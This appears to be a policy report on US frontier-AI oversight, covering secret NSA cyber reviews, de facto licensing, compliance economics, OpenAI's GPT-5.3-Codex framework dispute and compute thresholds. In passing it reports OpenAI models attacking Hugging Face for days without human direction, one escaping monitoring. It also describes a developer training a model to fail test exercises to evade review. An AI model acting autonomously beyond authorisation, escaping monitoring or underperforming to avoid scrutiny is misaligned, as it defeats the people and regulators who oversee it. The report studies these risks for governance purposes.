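Published exercises can also stop measuring what a model can do. A developer that wants to avoid review would prefer a low score, whereas the usual worry with benchmarks is that a model has seen the answers and scores too high. Suppose that a test has 200 exercises, that a model can solve 60% of them, and that the government reviews any model that scores 50% or more. If the developer knew 60 of the exercises and trained the model to fail them, the model would solve 60% of the other 140, or 84, and score 42%. It would then escape review, though it would be just as dangerous on everything else.

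A secret threshold is useful for a similar reason, since a developer cannot aim just below a number it does not know. The government can also move the threshold quickly. Sanders explains that a fixed threshold captures more models as the technology spreads, while a rising one captures only the most advanced. A classified process gives officials more freedom to choose between them, but the public has to trust them to choose well. Sanders adds that evaluators often keep their questions secret while publishing their methods and results, even for cyber risks.

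#### The case against it

Companies and their customers cannot prepare for criteria they do not know. Security teams lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, told Roytburg (2026) that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was making its decision.

The framework also affects competition among companies, most of which have not read it. Those at the August meeting know at least part of what officials want, while smaller competitors have to decide whether to volunteer for a review whose terms they have not seen. Nolan found that small and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models. However, excluding open models from the framework could also help their developers by leaving them with fewer regulatory obstacles.

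Companies also have no clear way to appeal. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS notes that the order does not specify how to resolve disagreements between the government and a company about whether a model is covered. A company might be able to challenge an export control under some other law, but a lawsuit would probably take far longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

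Because the review is secret, outside researchers cannot find out whether the benchmark is a poor guide to real attacks, or suggest a better one. Officials could also favour a friendly company without anyone noticing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Adam Conner, describes a hypothetical case in which the government gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. Nobody has shown that such favouritism has happened, but published criteria would make it much easier to detect.

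#### What the government could publish

The order classifies only the benchmarking process. It does not require secrecy for the voluntary framework, most of which reportedly concerns definitions and procedures.

| Part of the review | Harm from publishing it | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Current exercises and unrepaired flaws | Attackers could use the flaws, and developers could train against the exercises | Keep secret, and publish old exercises once the flaws are fixed |
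| Exact threshold score | Developers could aim just below it | Describe in words the ability it represents, and keep the number secret |
| Definitions, deadlines and deciding officials | Almost none | Publish |
| Security terms for submitted models | Some details could help a thief | Publish the general terms |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Very little | Publish, and consider keeping some partners' names secret |
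| Yearly totals of models reviewed, delayed and changed | Very little | Publish |
| Route for disputing a decision | None | Publish |

In a September letter, a coalition of left- and right-leaning groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for roughly this division. The groups accept that the government may withhold some portions of the framework for national security, but ask it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

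The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. For the classified part, it recommends that federally funded research centres, such as one run by MITRE, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. An assessor could tell the NSA that its benchmark was poor without revealing the exercises. The public would still have to trust the assessor's judgment, and the extra step would take time.

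### What makes a voluntary review binding

The export control on Anthropic's models is the best evidence of compulsion. It had legal force and took both models off the market within days of their release. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dismissed the White House's concerns about Fable 5's safeguards beforehand. Other developers could reasonably conclude that ignoring the government's objections is risky, even though the order lets them decline a review.

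A simple calculation shows how small that risk needs to be. Suppose that a review delays a release by *d* days, and that refusing brings a suspension of *L* days with probability *p*. A day of suspension after launch costs *k* times as much as a day's delay before it, because customers already depend on the model. A company that wants to minimise its losses will cooperate when

*p* × *k* × *L* > *d*.

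If the review takes the full 30 days, with no overlap with the company's own preparations, and a day of suspension costs the same as a day of delay (*k* = 1), then a suspension as long as Fable 5's (*L* = 19) would never make cooperation worthwhile. But much of the review could run alongside the company's final tests. If it adds only five days, and a day of suspension costs three times as much as a day of delay, the company should cooperate whenever it puts the chance of suspension above about 9%. A company preparing to sell shares would have even more reason to cooperate. Semafor noted in June that Anthropic's planned public offering added to the pressure on it to settle with officials.

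Developers may be volunteering for pre-release review because they fear retaliation, but the evidence is circumstantial. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company. According to The Next Web, the dispute arose because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This shows that the government will punish an AI company that defies it, but the dispute was about the terms of military use, not pre-release review. Caleb Withers of CNAS still expects developers to consider the designation when deciding whether to volunteer.

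Conner argues that OpenAI certainly took note of Anthropic's treatment when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. The timing fits, since OpenAI's limited preview came two weeks after the export controls. Tom's Hardware (2026) also cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had started working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI may have complied out of fear, concern about security, or a desire for good relations with a large customer.

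Government contracts could put strong pressure on developers to take part in the review, because an agency can refuse to buy from those that decline. The Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos in September, which shows that the government is willing to exclude a leading model. But there is no public evidence that any agency has made a contract depend on taking part in the review. OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation includes what the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls a "procurement gate", but Congress has not enacted it.

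Companies may also join because they expect to benefit. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A favourable review might reassure customers, and participating companies can influence which partners get early access. These benefits would be enough to explain why some companies volunteer, even without any threat.

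Critics on both left and right call the result de facto licensing. Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was heading for a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". CSET analyst Jessica Ji calls it a system of "soft compliance" in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. She says that once the White House considers a model a security risk, the company has no room to refuse.

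The release of GPT-5.6 resembled licensing, because OpenAI had the model ready but waited for the government's approval before releasing it. The system as a whole is less like licensing. A true licence would be required for every covered release, and a company would break the law by going ahead without one. A licensing statute would also normally tell applicants what they had to show and let them challenge a refusal. Developers now have more legal freedom than licence applicants would, but much less idea of what the government will accept.

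## How companies read requirements that do not say what is enough

Before any official says how much safety work is enough, a developer has to decide how much to do. In *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed that such uncertainty can lead a company to take too little care or too much. A company may take too little because it might escape punishment if a court sets a low standard or never hears the case. But each extra precaution makes a finding of fault less likely, so a company that fears a large penalty may keep adding precautions after they have stopped doing much good. In their analysis, slight uncertainty about the standard tends to cause excessive care, and too little care becomes more likely when the uncertainty is wide.

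### What an unknown bar does to spending

An invented example shows both effects. An adequate safety programme for a new model costs somewhere between $5 million and $25 million, and every figure in that range is equally likely. The company wants to minimise its spending plus its expected fines. If it spends *x* million dollars, with *x* between 5 and 25, the chance that it has spent too little is (25 − *x*)/20. With a fine of *F* million dollars and a chance *p* that a regulator examines the company, its expected cost is

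*x* + *p* × *F* × (25 − *x*)/20.

The company's expected cost is a straight line in *x*, so it is lowest at one end of the range. A company that spent only $5 million would almost certainly fall short anyway, so it would do better to keep the money. Its best choice is either to spend nothing and expect to pay *p* × *F*, or to spend $25 million and be safe from any fine. It spends the $25 million only when *p* × *F* is more than $25 million.

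If the fine is certain but only $1 million, the most California can charge for one violation of SB 53, the company spends nothing. If the fine is $600 million, roughly the EU's 3% ceiling for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the company spends the $25 million only if the chance of examination exceeds about 4.2% (25/600).

If the company knew the bar was $15 million, the average of the range, it would comply whenever the chance of examination exceeded 2.5%. The table shows how much it would spend when the fine is $600 million.

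| Chance of examination | Bar known to be $15m | Bar between $14m and $16m | Bar between $5m and $25m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3% | $15m | $16m | Nothing |
| 5% | $15m | $16m | $25m |

At a 3% chance of examination, wide uncertainty about the bar leads the company to spend nothing on safety. At 5%, it leads the company to spend $10 million more than the average bar. Narrowing the range to between $14 million and $16 million removes most of both errors, so a regulator that cannot yet name an exact figure can help a lot by ruling out the extreme ones. Precision doesn't help when the fine is only $1 million, because the company would ignore the bar even if it knew the exact figure.

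The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that every figure is equally likely. If figures near the middle were more likely, some companies would choose an amount in between.

The example also omits most of the reasons companies have for being careful. Losing reputation and customers works like a larger fine. If a $1 million penalty also led to the loss of $99 million in contracts, the company would spend the $25 million whenever the chance of examination exceeded 25%. Victims can sue after an accident, so lawsuits matter even to a company that expects no inspection. Managers and staff may also care about the harm itself, whether or not anyone would catch them.

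### Meeting the part of a rule that others can see

The example treats safety as a single quantity that an examiner can measure. In practice, outsiders can easily see a published framework, but not how well a filter stops a determined attacker. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that makes separate choices about the safety work outsiders can easily see and the work they can't.

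In this model, the vendor first decides how easy its system will be to audit and how much effort to put into preventing harm. Buyers set a minimum for auditability. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and the regulator can penalise only harm for which there is evidence. The vendor meets the auditability minimum exactly, because going further costs money and produces more evidence against it. How much harm the vendor prevents depends on how likely it is to get caught. Customers who cannot easily switch to another vendor gain little from monitoring, so they do less of it, which gives the vendor less reason to prevent harm.

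In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing. When switching is difficult and nobody independent audits the system, the vendor's efforts reduce this to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding a strong independent audit lowers it to zero. These figures come from assumed values, so only their order means much.

The result applies imperfectly to catastrophic risks. Customers in the model bear part of the harm and have some reason to look for it, but most victims of an epidemic would not be the developer's customers. The auditor in the model can also produce real evidence of the product's safety. Without a trusted test, an auditor may only be able to check the documents, which the vendor already gets right.

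#### Edelman's account of symbolic compliance

A company's visible measures can also change what the law comes to require, an idea the sociologist Lauren Edelman developed by studying American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers without defining it. Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) traces how employers responded, using a survey of 346 organisations. Many created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. These measures showed that an employer was paying attention to the law, whether or not they changed whom its managers hired.

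In Edelman's account, personnel specialists and lawyers recommend such a structure as protection against lawsuits, and other employers copy it until it seems like something any responsible employer would have. Employers then cite it in court, and judges begin to treat its presence as evidence of fair treatment, so companies help shape the law that governs them.

Internal grievance procedures developed this way. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger found that personnel professionals promoted these procedures as protection against liability before the courts had given them much reason to. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that employers could defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. Employers commonly use a grievance procedure to show this.

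Edelman and colleagues tested the wider claim in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to infer fair treatment from the existence of such structures. They did so most often when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on something nobody could observe directly.

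This evidence covers one area of law in one country, and published opinions leave out the many disputes that settle. A judge may also be right to rely on a structure if it works, and some do seem to work. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) and found that making particular people responsible for diversity led to larger gains for women and Black employees in management than diversity training did. An outsider has to look at results to find out whether a visible structure has any effect.

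Catastrophic AI risks offer few results to judge a safety programme by, since a weak programme and a strong one can both go years without a disaster. A judge or regulator would therefore be ruling on a programme whose effectiveness they could not observe, and Edelman and colleagues found the most deference in that situation. But there is no line of court decisions on safety frameworks yet, and the EU's code is explicit that following it does not prove compliance.

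#### The people who carry out the rules

Weak compliance can also be less calculated, as when employees do not know how to put an abstract rule into practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of people who work on responsible AI in companies. Awareness has grown, the work has become more routine, and companies increasingly use toolkits, guidelines and internal policies. But practitioners still often lack the training and organisational support to apply them, and the tools rarely fit the product or its stage of development.

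On this evidence, a regulator that makes a duty stricter without explaining what it requires may get more documents but little extra safety. Deng and colleagues recommend rules that people can implement and that hold companies accountable for substance more than procedure.

Most of the evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers. Interviews featured in 106 of the studies, and only two studies included controlled experiments. The review covers many subjects besides severe risks, including fairness and privacy, and it stops in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Frontier developers have specialist safety teams, so a lack of training probably explains less of their behaviour than it does elsewhere.

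### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it read its Preparedness Framework in opposite ways on two open questions: whether the model had reached the framework's High level for cyber capability, and which safeguards the framework required if it had.

#### Whether the model was High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid detection. OpenAI had a benchmark for each skill. Passing all three was necessary but not sufficient for a High capability rating, because none of the benchmarks included a well-defended target.

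GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its clearest gain was in simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule the possibility out.

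Because of this decision, OpenAI activated safeguards against misuse, including a system that checks cyber-related conversations and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions. Its framework forbids release of a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and the company itself decided that they were. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking one layer of these safeguards had found six techniques that defeated it on every test request. Britain's AI Security Institute had developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it could still detect and ban the users responsible.

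#### Which safeguards followed

The disputed safeguards concern misalignment, where a model deceives its developer or works against it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from before the dispute, interpreted a High cyber rating as "probably" triggering misalignment safeguards when OpenAI used a model widely inside the company.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, read the framework the same way and argued that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In the system card, it also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High model needed the safeguards. It promised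 to clarify its intended meaning in later versions.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project also objected that an earlier OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous at all.

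OpenAI read the capability question cautiously, assuming that the model was High in cyber although it could not show this. It read the safeguard question narrowly because it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it had no robust test or threshold for that ability.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis, but Irregular had to restart it when it asked for hints or gave up. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

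There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's interpretation, since a model that can break into computers but cannot sustain a plan is much less likely to sabotage its developer or escape. OpenAI also disclosed its interpretation when it released the model. However, a company that makes a safeguard depend on an ability it cannot measure decides for itself when the safeguard applies. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Doing so here would favour the Midas Project, but no court has decided whether that approach applies to a safety framework.

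The burden of compliance may explain the difference between the two readings. OpenAI had spent months building its misuse safeguards, so it could treat the model as High and still release it. It was less ready for the misalignment safeguards. It monitored internal use only after the fact, and conceded that this would not have been adequate to justify internal deployment if the stricter safeguards had applied.

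Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing needed. That system is more demanding than anything the Midas Project asked for in February, so the disputed safeguards would probably have added less.

#### What happened next

By early December the state had announced no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. The attack on Hugging Face in July, in which OpenAI's models operated for days without human direction, reopened the argument. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated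 what the model could do.

The attack shows the danger of waiting for evidence of an ability before monitoring for it. It involved later, more capable models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy or that OpenAI broke the law in February.

It also started a second argument, over how to read OpenAI's definition of its Critical level. OpenAI had pledged to halt development of any model that reached that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach it by finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had probably done so, but told Nolan that the phrase might mean a model must find flaws that give an attacker control of a whole operating system. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had met the definition.

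OpenAI was more cautious with its next model. In August it said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and in September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. By then it had announced a rewrite of the whole framework. It had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

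The state's lawsuit may still test whether OpenAI follows its own rules. In its November complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that the department is also watching other developers.

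### Scoring the frameworks

One company's dispute cannot show whether developers' promises are usually specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. They work, or worked at the time, for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, the supporting quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

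The criteria fall into four groups. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including unfamiliar ones. Risk analysis covers how much risk it accepts and which measurements would show that it had exceeded that level. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

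| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The criteria carry different weights, so the totals depend on judgments about which practices matter most. The average of the four figures in the last column matches the overall figure of 54%, as it would if the four areas counted equally. Equal weights are simple but debatable. A company that scored 60% for governance and 20% for risk analysis would average 40% across those two areas, but 30% if risk analysis counted three times as much as governance.

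Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that this language makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its promise. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry become less strict.

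One objection to the study is that it draws its scoring criteria from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which can attach probabilities to many of their risks because they have decades of accidents and equipment failures to learn from. A frontier developer that gave an exact probability of an AI-assisted epidemic would mostly be guessing, and scoring it highly for precision might reward false confidence. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. SaferAI's staff also helped to develop the criteria, so the scores partly measure agreement with the organisation's view of good risk management.

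The 54% figure partly weakens this objection, because it includes only what at least one frontier developer had already promised. Even the best practices score just 39% in risk analysis, which fits the explanation that nobody knows how to do it well. In governance, however, they score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Companies can appoint a senior risk officer or involve internal auditors without new science, yet the median score for a risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Much of the shortfall in governance is therefore a choice, though a small company may have better reasons than a large one for not hiring a separate executive.

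The scores measure companies' written promises, not whether they follow their frameworks or how carefully they work. Since the scoring, Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, Google DeepMind published a new version of its own in April, and OpenAI announced its rewrite in August. The individual scores are now a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect, and ranking companies today would require scoring the new texts.

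### Telling cautious, minimal and formal readings apart

A company that reads a requirement cautiously resolves doubt in favour of more protection. One that reads it minimally does only what the narrowest defensible interpretation requires, and one that treats it as a formality produces a document or a committee without changing any decision. OpenAI read one requirement cautiously and another minimally, so these labels describe individual decisions better than whole companies.

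| What outsiders can look for | Cautious | Minimal | Merely formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is incomplete | The company assumes the danger is present until tests rule it out | It withholds a safeguard until tests show the need | It runs no test that could settle the matter |
| The wording is unclear | It follows the stricter meaning or clarifies the text before release | It chooses the narrower meaning and explains this at release or later | It keeps the wording too loose to break |
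| A model changes | It tests the new version | It argues that the old tests still apply | It has no rule for when to test again |
| A result is close to the limit | It adds a safety margin | It releases the model just under the limit | It has no measurable limit |
| The law requires a framework | The legal document contains its main promises | The legal document contains fewer promises than the voluntary one | The legal document describes procedures that commit it to nothing |

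Several public cases fit these signs, although the fullest account of them comes from the Midas Project, a party to the dispute with OpenAI. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 2026 update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini 3. Google had committed to new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that its evaluation of the older model applied, then said it had run further safety tests. The first reply looks minimal. Further tests would be more cautious, but outsiders could not check that claim without the results.

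xAI had a precise limit and still found room for interpretation. Its framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing the framework, it released a programming model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not cover a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%. A single score just under a limit may be chance, but a series of them would suggest that the company was aiming for it.

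According to Gallagher, just before SB 53 took effect Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed promises stayed in its voluntary policy. This is how a company would respond to a law that penalises it only for breaking its own promises, and the separation may have led Anthropic to keep the voluntary policy more ambitious. But someone who wants to know what the state can enforce has to read the less detailed compliance framework.

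The pressure behind such choices can also affect the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that its promise to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026, had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious of a reassuring test result when the opposite result would have been expensive for the company.

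For the same reason, the best evidence of a company's caution is a voluntary decision that sets back its own work. OpenAI made such a decision in August when it responded to Astra by pausing about two weeks of training and putting its largest run on hold, but it was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. A similar decision before an accident would be more convincing, but outsiders rarely learn about those because they can't tell a quietly postponed release from one that was never ready. A regulator that can demand internal records could ask each developer which releases its framework had delayed or changed, and how long any delays lasted.

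## How early defaults become hard to change

Developers and lawmakers use thresholds, definitions and tests that they adopted because nothing better was available. Once other people rely on one of these early defaults, it can survive even after someone finds a better alternative, because replacing it is expensive or requires many parties to switch together. Economists call this lock-in but disagree about how much harm it does.

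### Why nobody moves first

The classic account is economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose between two technologies one at a time, in random order. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If a person's preference for B is worth *d*, and each additional user is worth *r*, that person will still choose A once A's lead in users exceeds *d*/*r*. A few early choices can therefore, by chance, give one technology a large enough lead that everyone who arrives later adopts it, even if it is the worse of the two.

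The same thing could happen to a safety test. Suppose five developers use the same method to test for biological uplift. The method is worth 10 to each developer, plus 2 for every developer that uses it, because shared use makes results comparable and gives outside evaluators more practice, so each developer gets 20. Then somebody invents a better method, worth 15 plus 2 for every developer that uses it.

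| Developers using the new method | Value to each developer on the old method | Value to each developer on the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 18 | 17 |
| 2 | 16 | 19 |
| 3 | 14 | 21 |
| 4 | 12 | 23 |
| 5 | – | 25 |

If all five developers switched from the early default, each would get 25 instead of 20. But a developer that switched alone would drop to 17, so none does. A regulator could end this lock-in by setting a date by which all five must switch, which no single developer has the power to do.

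This lock-in is also fragile. Once one developer has moved, a second gains by following (19 instead of 18), and the remaining three gain more. A developer that was sure of being followed would accept the temporary loss. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that firms will all switch if they all prefer the new standard and know this about each other, but can get stuck when each is unsure what the others want. A public commitment from one or two large developers might therefore work as well as an official date.

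Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that a standard can persist without being inefficient. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they set aside choices that look mistaken only in hindsight and ask whether people at the time could have corrected a mistake at a cost lower than the benefit. They doubt that many convincing examples exist. The most famous candidate is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived even though the rival Dvorak layout was faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak and that the layout's inventor had been involved in producing some of it.

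Their objection applies to the example, where switching is worth 5 to each developer. If retraining staff and losing comparability with old results would cost each of them 6, they are right to keep the old method. The age of a default is not evidence that it does harm. A critic would have to name an alternative that is available now and show that its benefits exceed the cost of switching. There should also be signs that people keep the default because they cannot coordinate, such as developers saying they would switch if the others did.

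Laws also persist because they change only when someone with the authority to change them acts, a factor that Arthur's model leaves out. A common switching date does not help if the legislature will not vote for one.

### How 10²⁶ outlived the order that introduced it

The compute threshold is a well-documented early default. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined the models it covered partly by what they could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to obtain biological weapons. Officials could not apply that definition until someone had tested a model, so the order included a temporary compute threshold. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting and to update them regularly. "Until such technical conditions are defined", companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations,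 or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data.

Commerce never replaced the placeholder. It surveyed developers in January 2024 and proposed a quarterly reporting rule that September, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposed rule reused the order's technical conditions, which Commerce promised to update as the technology advanced. The rule was still not final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

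By then the 10²⁶ threshold had spread. California's SB 1047 used it in 2024, and SB 53 used it again eight months after the revocation. The final version of New York's RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill adopted the same test, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also used it. CSIS reports that a possible federal bill draws on the core elements of the state bills.

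| Rule | Threshold | Status | Who could change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 | The Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ operations | In force | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training costs | Vetoed | A new state board |
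| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | In force | The legislature |
| Michigan's H.B. 4668 | $5 million spent on one model and $100 million over a year | Still a bill in mid-2026 | The legislature |

Copying better explains why the number survived than the order's legal force, which ended in January 2025. A legislature that borrows an existing number doesn't have to defend its own, and companies can comply more easily when the states agree. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the rules will become harder to follow if five or ten more states write their own definitions. As in Arthur's model, each state that adopts 10²⁶ gives the next one more reason to do the same. According to CSIS, state lawmakers also coordinated their efforts, and much the same experts, companies and campaign groups advised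 on the American bills and the EU's code.

A federal definition could lead California to change its compute threshold. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations to align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. No such definition currently exists. The federal executive has already abandoned the compute threshold it created as a default, since the June 2026 executive order uses a classified test of cyber capabilities instead.

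#### The EU's lower number

According to CSIS, the American threshold also served as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who settled on a number ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. CSIS, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI from May 2026, counts three models above 10²⁶ and about 15 more between the two thresholds. The real numbers are probably higher, since developers often keep their training compute secret. For instance, none of the three models is Anthropic's, yet Anthropic published a framework to comply with SB 53.

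Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The article names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold. A delegated act is much easier to adopt than a new statute, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ when CSIS made its comparison in mid-2026.

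### Why a fixed number drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed number of operations buys more ability every year. The Reason Foundation puts the historical pace at a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months. If a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after *t* months it will take

10²⁶ / 2^(*t*/16).

By December 2026, about 37 months after the order was published in October 2023, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of five, to 2 × 10²⁵ operations. By spring 2028 it would have fallen to 10²⁵, the EU's threshold. If efficiency doubled every eight months instead, the full tenfold drop would take just over two years.

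As companies use more computation to train each model, SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations starts to cover models that are well behind the frontier. Lawmakers would have to keep raising the threshold to cover only the few most advanced developers, but keep lowering it to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 is ambiguous about which purpose the threshold serves. It regulates "frontier" models, but does so because of the catastrophes they might cause.

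Some training methods make the count of computation uncertain. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) discusses distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less computation, so a company could use a large model to produce a small one that falls outside the law. An earlier version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, but legislators removed the clause. CSIS suggests they realised that another technique could produce small, powerful models that the clause didn't cover.

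Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular use, creates the reverse problem. SB 53 counts the computation in every stage of training. Curl points out that Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, using a version above the threshold, it might legally become a frontier developer. It might not know this, because Alibaba had not disclosed how much computation Qwen took. Curl suggests counting all the computation but covering only companies with a substantial business in developing AI.

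### The case for a rough number

Defenders of compute thresholds usually describe them as only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use them to decide which models to examine more closely, not which safeguards a model needs. Thresholds suit that purpose because they are easy to apply and available early. A developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use, and outsiders can estimate the amount from the number of chips and the length of the run. A capability test is more informative, but nobody can run it until the model exists.

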